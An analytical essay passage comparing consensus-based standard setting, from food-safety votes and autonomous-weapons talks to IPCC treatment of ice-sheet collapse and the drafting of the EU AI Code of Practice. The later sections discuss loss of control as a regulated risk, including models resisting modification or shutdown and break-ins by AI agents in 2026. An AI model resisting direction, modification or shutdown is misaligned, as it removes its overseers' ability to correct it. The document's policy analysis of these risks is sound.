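The remaining participants finished the code a year later, though after the walkout they could no longer claim that it represented everyone. Its recommendations encouraged companies to be open about how they used the technology but did not require consent. The advertisers' departure from Do Not Track did far more damage than this walkout, because the standard could work only if advertisers changed what they did. People who leave can effectively veto a rule that depends on their cooperation, which is also why it matters when AI companies decline to sign the EU code.

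The privacy groups had a better alternative than the advertisers' opponents did, because Illinois already had a law on biometric data. Facebook users sued the company under that law over the tagging of faces in photographs, and in 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement.

### Thirteen years in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons limits arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus and apply the term much more strictly than ISO does. One government's objection is enough to stop a decision, so every party is a veto player. In 2013 the parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person approving each strike.

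A large majority of governments wants rules. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, backed further talks by 166 to 3. But its resolutions don't bind states, and the convention's experts still had to work by consensus. At their session in September 2026, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours proposing changes to a draft. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that the draft lost passages that required autonomous systems to work predictably and reliably, asked users to consider ethics, and provided for a person to check any target an AI had identified. The two delegations had about ten lawyers each, nearly twice as many as the others, and smaller countries could not keep up with the edits.

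Governments met again in November to decide whether to start negotiations. Russia held up the opening in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

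Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed through the last night of the talks. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is informative whether or not one supports that cause. The week began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three the wording was that the parties would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with its legal force left open.

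The meeting's Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate. One pro-treaty diplomat told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." States that are developing these weapons therefore have a reason to let the talks continue.

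The majority could leave and negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments frustrated by the same convention did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The terms of those treaties are far stronger than the convention was likely to produce. Most countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably begin without the states whose weapons it most needed to cover.

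### Speed, content and compliance

| | Codex votes | Do Not Track | Facial recognition code | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Two years from the 2010 deadlock on ractopamine; over 20 years without a decision on the milk hormone | Eight years | 28 months | 13 years, with at least two more to come |
| Content | Exact numerical limits | Two complete texts, neither of them a final standard | Voluntary advice without a duty to obtain consent | A plan to draft an instrument by 2028 |
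| Compliance | The main opponents kept their bans | Very few websites | Left to each company | No new rules to follow yet |
| Losers' acceptance | Reservations and continued resistance | Privacy advocates turned to other signals and to legislation | Privacy groups rejected the process | The pro-treaty majority agreed to a text it disliked |

Voting produced the most precise text, but it could not make the governments that lost apply it. Negotiators working by consensus in Geneva got every government's formal assent by removing nearly everything that a government might have refused to do. Speed depended less on the procedure than on whether somebody could force a decision. Codex members could call a vote, and they eventually did so to decide on ractopamine, but they also used a vote to postpone the decision on the milk hormone.

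Facts mattered most in the food disputes, where two scientific bodies read the same data differently. But the EU's policy on growth promotion and the exporters' wish to sell meat would have divided the members even if the scientists had agreed. The privacy disputes were mainly about interests. Everyone in the Do Not Track group accepted that advertisers followed people across websites, and they argued over how much of this tracking advertisers would have to give up. In Geneva, governments disagreed about whether the existing laws of war were enough, which is partly a legal question. But *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) noted that the states reluctant to accept binding rules were those that had the technology.

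## The climate panel and ice-sheet collapse

Codex governments took advice from a scientific committee and then voted on how to act on it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, asks scientists and governments to agree on a single account of the evidence, without recommending a policy. In 2007 its scientists had to describe the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, a very harmful outcome that they did not know how to estimate. They left most of it out of their numbers, and researchers have since studied that decision in detail.

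### Authors, reviewers and governments

The IPCC has three working groups, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways of limiting it. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and each group's elected bureau chooses from the nominees and can add other experts. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), the authors should reflect the range of scientific views and include people from developing countries and newcomers to the process. Experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and authors' replies. Authors must also record well-supported views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus.

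Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, but they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They work by consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence. According to *Politics of approval*, they often receive the final draft only a day or even an hour before the session opens, and the session is their last opportunity to shape the text. In 2014 they deleted charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Hulme notes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that the rules allow formal minority reports on a summary but hardly anyone uses them.

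The summary must be consistent with the chapters, which gives the authors some protection against governments that want to change a finding. But authors may revise a chapter after the session to match the approved summary, provided they list the changes.

### Calibrated language

The IPCC uses two scales for uncertainty. "Confidence" runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. "Likelihood" gives a probability. "Virtually certain" means at least 99 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "likely" at least 66, while "unlikely" means at most 33 per cent and "very unlikely" at most 10.

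Socolow (2011), in *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements*, points out that overlapping categories can make a disagreement look like a consensus. If one expert puts the probability of an outcome at 93 per cent and another puts it at 81, both can sign a sentence calling it likely, although the first should have called it very likely.

His main example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2007 the panel judged that it was likely to be between 2 and 4.5°C. If "likely" means a 66 per cent chance here and the remainder is split evenly between higher and lower values, the chance of more than 4.5°C is 17 per cent, or about one in six. The panel wrote that substantially higher values "cannot be excluded", without giving that figure.

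Socolow asked why, and Martin Manning, one of the working group's leaders, told him the authors had been split. Some thought values above 4.5°C very unlikely, while others thought nobody could pin down the probability. Socolow then examined eleven estimates of that probability from the research literature. Five were between 3 and 9 per cent, four were between 22 and 28, and the other two were 14 and 48. He would have preferred the authors to write that some of them believed the chance was 17 per cent and others 5, and to explain why. The vaguer wording was already in the final draft of the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* before governments approved it, so they did not impose it.

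### What the 2007 range left out

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the world's seas by about 5 metres. In 2001 IPCC authors expected it to remain stable through 2100. Early the next year, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, floating ice along the Antarctic Peninsula, disintegrated within about five weeks. The glaciers behind it then flowed faster, apparently because the shelf no longer held them back. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce the disintegration or the faster flow.

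In its approved 2007 summary, the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. In the column heading, it described this as a range "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". It had assumed that the ice sheets would keep losing ice through faster flow at the average rate of 1993 to 2003. Below the table, it explained that the top of the range for each emissions scenario would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if this loss grew in proportion to warming. It could not exclude a larger increase, and said it understood the process too poorly to give an upper bound. Elsewhere in the summary, it wrote that there was "no consensus" on the magnitude of these changes in ice flow.

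A constant rate was close to the most optimistic assumption that IPCC (2007) considered, though it sounds neutral. In the chapter behind the summary, IPCC (2007) also tested whether the recent acceleration might be temporary and fade over about a century. That lowered the projection by only 2 centimetres, while a growing loss would add 10 to 20 centimetres.

Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues criticised the result in *Science* that September (quoted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*). The 2001 report had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres, so readers could conclude that the danger had shrunk just as observations suggested it was growing. The critics argued that policymakers remember numbers and lose sight of caveats. The IPCC had explained in a footnote that the 2001 report's ranges would have been similar if it had treated uncertainty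 in the same way. A reply in January 2008 called several of the critics' statements misleading, according to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008).

The approval stage seems to have made the warning clearer. The final draft gave a central estimate for each scenario and implied that faster ice flow might add 3 to 11 centimetres. The approved version removes the central estimates, places the exclusion directly above the numbers, and gives a larger possible addition. The two texts do not show who asked for these changes, but governments at least accepted a stronger caveat than the one they had received.

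### How the authors reached their decision

*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) reconstructs the decision from interviews and IPCC documents. The main cause was that new observations had discredited the models. But changes to the writing teams and the report's structure also made it harder for IPCC authors to agree on what to do instead.

The demand for consensus did not force the 2007 authors to omit an estimate. Authors who disagreed about climate sensitivity printed the full spread of published results in their chapter, and the working group on effects gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea-level rise and stated its confidence in that range. No interviewee mentioned pressure to agree. *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012) reprints the passages that report these findings, with comments by Judith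 Curry, a climate scientist and frequent critic of the IPCC. She thinks the 2001 authors were overconfident and that the 2007 authors should have said openly what had changed and why.

According to *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013), the 2007 authors had at least four options. They could have used the existing models with a warning, presented several rough estimates side by side, labelled their figures a probable lower bound, or left out future changes in ice flow. They chose the last. Several later defended this choice as the best judgement they could make at the time, partly because the rougher methods were new and had not passed peer review.

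That is a reasonable defence of not publishing a number for the ice, but a weaker one of publishing an upper figure of 59 centimetres that many readers would take as the worst case. The panel could have called the range a probable lower bound without a new method, as long as its members agreed that faster ice loss was a more serious possibility than slower loss.

### The 2013 and 2021 reports

| Report | Projected rise by about 2100, lowest to highest scenario | Rapid changes in ice flow |
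|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9 to 88 cm | West Antarctica expected to stay stable this century |
| 2007 | 18 to 59 cm | Future changes excluded |
| 2013 | 28 to 98 cm | Included, except for a collapse of Antarctic ice resting below sea level |
| 2021 | 28 to 101 cm | Better-understood changes included; collapse described in a separate storyline |

The scenarios and starting dates differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. By 2013 the panel had enough new research to include changes in ice flow. It said that only a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet resting on land below sea level could push sea-level rise well above the range this century. It had medium confidence that such a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre. It also reported that some statistical methods gave results up to twice as high, and that scientists disagreed about whether to trust them.

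In the following years, researchers proposed that tall ice cliffs might collapse under their own weight once the ice shelves in front of them had gone. *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections* (Kopp, DeConto and colleagues, 2017) found that this process could greatly increase sea-level projections for the period after 2050 if emissions stayed high. Others asked experts directly for their probabilities. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reported a median estimate that ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100 in a world 5°C warmer, with a one in twenty chance of more than 178 centimetres.

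The 2021 report kept such results out of its main range but described them in a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline, a step-by-step account of how a bad outcome could unfold. In it, ice shelves break up early, the cliffs and glaciers behind them collapse, and Greenland melts faster than expected. The report said that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, and marked this as low confidence. The wording resembles the earlier "cannot be excluded", but the 2021 report also gave the size of the rise, the dates and the mechanism.

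Describing a mechanism also lets researchers test it. In 2024 a team at Dartmouth College used detailed models to examine the Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica and concluded that a rapid collapse this century is highly unlikely, according to SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024). Their result makes one way the storyline could happen less plausible but doesn't rule out the others.

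### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues think the 2007 decision was part of a pattern. They argue that scientists value restraint and detachment, and therefore demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Their argument builds on Hansen (2007), in which the climate scientist James Hansen recalled that researchers who dismissed an early warning about West Antarctica seemed more authoritative than the man who gave it.

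Their evidence comes partly from comparing forecasts with outcomes. The IPCC's 2001 report implied that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than the models had projected, and none of the projections allowed for greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost. Scientists also described the bias in interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many scenarios scientists' best guesses were worse than the ones they published.

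The record is less one-sided than this suggests. The IPCC's first report overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, as Brysse and colleagues acknowledge. Several of the reviews they cite analyse much the same sea-level data, so they are not independent confirmations. Oppenheimer also co-wrote the 2007 critique, the reconstruction and the least-drama paper. One of their examples looks weaker now. They complained that in 2007 the IPCC had paid little attention to simulations in which climate sensitivity had a nearly 5 per cent chance of exceeding 8°C, but by 2021 the IPCC considered it very likely that the true value was between 2 and 5°C. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the climate researcher Alexis Berg also rejects the idea that the field badly underestimated climate change.

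RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, offers another explanation for the same examples, which is that scientists prefer quantitative to qualitative reasoning. If so, they would leave out whatever they cannot model, whether or not it is alarming. An omission in the economics of climate change fits this explanation better. Oppenheimer and colleagues noted that most estimates of the cost of cutting emissions ignored the way climate policy can speed up invention. Leaving that out probably makes the cuts look more expensive than they would be, which a dislike of drama does not explain. Both explanations predict that a panel on AI would leave out loss of control, because it is both dramatic and very hard to model.

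Caution also has a practical justification. Shanklin argues that people stop listening to scientists who raise false alarms, even when the danger is real. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then said it would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. When the mistake came to light in 2010, critics used it against the entire report, and governments had the panel's procedures reviewed.

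Brysse and colleagues ask in reply what credibility is for if scientists do not use it to warn people. Both concerns are legitimate, but they conflict less than they seem to. The Himalayan claim did damage because it was wrong and stated with great confidence. The 2021 storyline carried less of this risk because the panel separated it from the main projection and said it had low confidence in it.

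### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI panel could easily repeat the 2007 mistake. It can count incidents and report test scores, but it may mention loss of control only in a caveat that few readers remember. It could instead publish the range of its members' estimates, as Socolow recommended, or describe a storyline and state its confidence in each step. Neither approach would require the members to agree on a probability.

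However, ice-sheet experts agree on more than AI experts do. They accept the same physics and can trace their disagreement to a particular process, such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs. AI researchers have no comparable theory of which goals a system will acquire in training. Climate scientists also have long records from tide gauges, satellites and ice cores, and they can study an earlier retreat of polar ice. About 125,000 years ago, when the polar regions were 3 to 5°C warmer than today, the sea stood 4 to 6 metres higher, mainly because of that retreat. AI researchers have no earlier loss of control over AI to study.

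The climate panel also has more time than an AI panel would. Even the fastest ice-sheet disintegration that O'Reilly and colleagues considered conceivable would take hundreds of years. The 2021 storyline came 19 years after Larsen B broke up, and an AI panel that took as long would be describing systems no longer in use.

Most IPCC authors work for universities and public institutes, and they can measure glaciers without the cooperation of oil companies. Sceptics have long accused them of exaggerating to win research grants, but they mostly do not depend on the industry whose effects they assess. An AI panel, by contrast, has to get much of its evidence about the most capable models from the companies that build them.

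These differences also make it unsafe to assume that an AI panel would err towards least drama. Brysse and colleagues trace the habit partly to geology, where nineteenth-century scientists came to regard catastrophes as unscientific explanations. AI research has no such tradition. AI experts' employers and earlier fears could bias their estimates in either direction, so a reader cannot correct a panel's estimate just by raising it.

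## AI principles and codes, draft by draft

Readers could see how the IPCC's warning about ice sheets changed by comparing the final draft with the summary that governments approved. The same method works for one set of principles and two European documents on AI. Their drafters all had to decide what to do about catastrophic risk, and the drafts and accounts of the process show what they kept, moved or cut.

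### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, invited researchers and company leaders to Asilomar, the conference centre where biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975. It wanted to find out whether people in AI agreed on how to manage the technology. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), staff collected recommendations from existing reports, looked for overlaps, surveyed attendees before the meeting and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed everyone on every version and kept 23 principles, each with support from at least 90 per cent of participants.

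The 90 per cent threshold at Asilomar was stricter than ISO's, since slightly more than a tenth of the participants could block a principle. But an ISO or IETF chair has to address a serious objection before moving on, while the Asilomar organisers could count the answers and drop any principle that fell short. They had also chosen the participants, so the vote did not show that 90 per cent of the field agreed.

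Principle 19 begins "There being no consensus" and advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Its supporters only had to agree that nobody knew what AI would be able to do, and they drew very different conclusions from the principle. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He was much more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, thought researchers should assume that AI would become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Both men signed, which makes this an incompletely theorised agreement in Sunstein's sense. It is a fairly weak one, because it doesn't commit anybody to a particular action.

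The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) also address catastrophe directly. Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation of catastrophic and existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is probability multiplied by harm, so two signatories can both vote for the principle and still disagree about how much to spend. For the same harm, a signatory who puts the probability at 10 per cent has endorsed a hundred times as much effort as one who puts it at 0.1 per cent.

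Under Principle 22, strict safety and control measures should apply to AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. This principle is more demanding, but it applies only if somebody builds such a system, so a sceptic who thinks nobody will can accept it without giving anything up. The institute counts more than 3,500 signatories to the principles, including about 1,200 AI or robotics researchers.

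### The EU expert group

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had less room to be vague. Its 52 members came from companies, universities and campaign groups, and after writing ethics guidelines they had to advise the Commission on policy and investment. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), released for public comment that December, lists five "critical concerns". Four were about identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, mass scoring of citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth was headed "Potential longer-term concerns".

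Members wrote above the whole list that they had not agreed on how concerning these areas were. They added a second warning above the longer-term concerns, calling that part "highly controversial" and again saying they had not agreed.

The text below that warning cautiously acknowledged that all current AI was limited to particular domains, that the long-term concerns were "by their very nature speculative", and that their probability might be very low. Its examples were artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. A footnote explained that a system that builds its own successors might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had put those values in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived the process. The only recommendation was to keep such possibilities in mind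 and fund efforts to reduce the uncertainty about them.

The journalists Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. In the final guidelines of April 2019, the examples appear only in a footnote, which says that some members consider them possible long-term risks and many others find them unrealistic, without giving either side's reasons. The final text still has a short paragraph that accepts that long-term concerns are conceivable and recommends assessing them regularly, so Klöver and Fanta slightly overstate the cut when they say the section disappeared completely. But the group removed the explanation of how a self-improving system might go wrong and the statement that members had failed to agree.

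Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, was assigned with Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They ran workshops and proposed several, including autonomous weapons and citizen scoring. Metzinger said that industry members then successfully pressed for the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" to be removed from the whole document. He called the result "ethics washing", meaning that companies prolong a debate about ethics to postpone binding laws.

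The membership gives his charge some support. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies, or 26 including trade associations, which is half the group. By their count, the group had just four ethicists, and ten members spoke for consumer or civil-rights organisations. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also thought industry dominated the group, and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the trade association Digitaleurope had worked to get "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

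Industry pressure explains the treatment of long-term risk less convincingly, because the members who reportedly threatened to leave over it were academics. Floridi had recently agreed to join an ethics board at Google, but he had also argued in print since at least 2016 that fears of superintelligence were unrealistic. Companies and sceptical ethicists may have wanted the same cut for different reasons. Neither Dignum nor Floridi had a formal veto, but their threat worked because ethics guidelines would have lost much of their authority if well-known ethicists had quit over them.

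Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject, according to *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019). Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had helped him with some of the writing.

### How the EU code was drafted

Five years after the expert group finished its guidelines, the disagreement came up again, this time where the wording had legal consequences. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". It defines these as risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had to turn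 this definition into a list of dangers companies must look for.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the launch on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Their four working groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical ways to reduce it, and governance inside companies. The Commission's AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interest in the outcome. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures. Bommasani, who later proposed the consensus process at NeurIPS, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

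The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. Participants sent 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Nobody voted, so participants who disagreed about whether loss of control was a real risk could neither block nor insist on a clause about it, and had to persuade the chairs instead. The chairs explained their changes in notes in the second and third drafts, so outsiders can follow their reasoning but can't tell who persuaded them.

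The chairs worked very fast for a text with legal effects. Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November, and the second draft came out three weeks later. They warned that, with so little time, they had mainly clarified and added detail, and that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not got to it yet.

### The risk list in four versions

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Other risks |
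|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Optional: signatories "may identify" others, such as major accidents, privacy infringements and surveillance |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight, including automated AI research | Signatories must consider infrastructure failures, privacy, illegal content, and large-scale effects on rights, health, democracy, the economy and the environment |
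| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control, including automated AI research | For "potential consideration": public health and safety, fundamental rights (now including discrimination), society as a whole. Compulsory only if reasonably foreseeable and specific to advanced capabilities |
| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Signatories must search for risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, then decide which are systemic |

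Loss of control was compulsory in every draft, a very different outcome from the expert group's. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) described it in one line as the inability to control powerful autonomous models. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave it the milder-sounding name "loss of human oversight" and placed automated AI research under it. In the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs restored the old name because participants had found it clearer.

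The definition of loss of control changed too. In the second and third drafts, the chairs tied it to threats to public safety or to large-scale threats to safety or security. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), it means people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The general definition of systemic risk still requires a large impact, but the entry for loss of control no longer mentions one. This probably makes the clause easier for a sceptic to work with, because a company can test whether a model resists being modified without taking a view on whether that could end in a catastrophe.

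The chairs also explained why they had included loss of control in the list of risks. The second draft gave their selection criteria, one of which was that major international documents sufficiently recognised the risk, and named four such documents, including the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*. This criterion let the chairs point to other bodies that had taken loss of control seriously, without settling how likely it was. The reasoning is a little circular, since Bengio also chaired that report. The AI Act provided firmer support. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions problems of control and alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Legislators had therefore put the subject on the agenda before the participants began work, so a sceptic had to argue for removing it.

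### The burden of proof

The chairs also moved the burden of proof onto developers. In the first draft, they suggested that a company facing a severe but uncertain risk should either mitigate it or "robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood" of its happening. That phrase is not in the final text, but a similar idea is. Signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. They also recognise the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from scientific data, and agree to take account of where current research is heading. A developer therefore cannot leave loss of control out of an assessment just because it has never happened.

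The final text is much less strict about how much risk is too much. Each signatory sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk in a safety and security framework. In the second draft, the chairs had still hoped for risk tiers on a fixed scale that would be comparable across companies "where possible". Under the final text, one company could tolerate a risk that another would refuse, if each could defend its choice to the AI Office. The chairs reached a common list of dangers partly by leaving this question to the companies.

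Companies must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and forecasts. The forecasting studies described above suggest that these estimates will differ widely between companies, and the Code does not require them to converge.

### The objection to speculative risks

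Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models, made the clearest attack on the list in *EU AI Act* (2025), published in March. The paper accepted only cyber offence as a risk that developers could measure and reduce with the methods then available. It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from the language models of the time. On manipulation, it found no convincing evidence that more advanced models played a major part in spreading misinformation. It did not consider loss of control plausible, calling it "closer to a science-fiction scenario".

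Hugging Face argued that a developer can show it has been careful only if researchers agree on what a careful test looks like, and for these three risks they did not. A large company with a secretive testing programme could always produce something that looked relevant, but a small team that shares its work and relies on published methods could not. A list meant to restrain the biggest developers might therefore protect them from competition. Hugging Face also rejected the expectation that only 5 to 15 companies would have models covered by these rules, because small teams were already building very capable ones. It suggested moving the three risks to the optional list, at least until the Code's next review in two years.

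Hugging Face had a commercial interest in light duties for open models, but its point about missing test methods was fair. Its judgement of which risks were plausible now looks weaker. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction, though none of them produced a system that people could not switch off.

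The chairs kept all four risks but made compliance easier for smaller developers in other ways. Under the final text, a company can skip some of the work if it shows that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on simple tests of relevant abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the company must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference model can come from another developer if the company has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the model's weights, so an open model may qualify. A model shown to be similarly safe or safer needs no outside evaluation. Small companies can also ask the AI Office for help arranging an outside evaluation.

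This compromise is sensible for developers whose models trail the most capable ones, but it doesn't help a small team whose open model is the most capable in the world, which was the case Hugging Face worried about.

### The demotion of fundamental rights

Other critics thought the compulsory list was too narrow. On 18 March 2025 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) complained that the third draft left discrimination and privacy off it. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights, and that recital 110 names discrimination and harm to privacy. Loss of control had stayed on the list because of the same recital.

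The chairs gave two reasons. They wanted the list to focus on risks specific to the most advanced models. They also wrote that other parts of the AI Act, or laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, were better suited to some risks they still considered serious.

The first reason follows from the Act's wording. If a model ranks job applicants unfairly, a lawyer can argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, however many people it harms, because much weaker models do the same. Large-scale cyberattacks fit the definition more easily because a model needs considerable skill to carry them out. The definition therefore favours new dangers over familiar ones, whereas a danger with no track record was at a disadvantage in most of the committees described so far.

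The second reason is weaker. The AI Act's other chapters mostly regulate particular systems, such as hiring software, and the companies that sell or use them. If a hundred hiring products are built on a biased model, only its developer may be able to fix the bias. The chairs made this argument themselves in the second draft, warning that a model could pass discriminatory patterns on to many products built on it. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, which were among the protections the chairs had pointed to.

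Critics won something back in the final text. In the third draft, the heading for these risks was "potential consideration", and companies had to assess them only if they were reasonably foreseeable. In the final text, every signatory has to list possible risks, using examples that include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material, the environment and concentration of power. It must then examine their characteristics and decide which are systemic. A company can still list discrimination, decide that it is not specific to advanced capabilities, and assess it no further, but it cannot do this with loss of control.

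The dispute between these critics and Hugging Face resembles the one between Gebru and Bender's camp and Bengio's, though the sides do not match exactly. Hugging Face wanted a shorter compulsory list, while the rights groups wanted a longer one. They therefore could not form a single coalition, which may have made it easier for the chairs to keep the four risks they had chosen.

### Industry objections and access to the chairs

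Companies mostly argued that the duties went further than the law. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a statement in the German parliament's lobby register, welcomes progress on transparency but calls other provisions too complex, too inflexible and "beyond AI Act requirements". It warns that they would use up limited resources for managing risk without a clear benefit.

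The chairs had already accepted some of this reasoning in the European Commission's third draft. They dropped a duty to record how many users a model has because the AI Act does not require it. They also narrowed a duty to publish safety frameworks and reports on individual models "to better align with the AI Act", requiring companies to publish only what was necessary for assessing and mitigating risk. They removed fixed six-monthly re-evaluations and all the performance indicators, many of which they thought companies could game. The number of safety commitments fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text. These figures exaggerate the change because the chairs merged overlapping commitments, but the duties did become more flexible in some respects.

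Some changes were fairly demanding for companies used to deciding for themselves who sees an unreleased model. Outside evaluators must test a model unless it is similarly safe to an existing one or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The chairs gave 20 business days as an example of an adequate period for most tests. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and results without the evaluators' permission.

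Critics suspected that the largest companies had too much influence anyway. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers, most prominently large American ones, had enjoyed privileged access to the chairs. Developers took part in the working groups like everybody else, but only they also attended separate workshops with the chairs in each round of drafting. The first of these workshops took place on 23 October 2024, before the first draft existed.

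The European Commission openly acknowledged these workshops and justified them by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to developers. It also said that the AI Office was making the discussions transparent. Article 56 of the AI Act also treats developers differently from other groups. The AI Office may invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other interested parties may "support the process".

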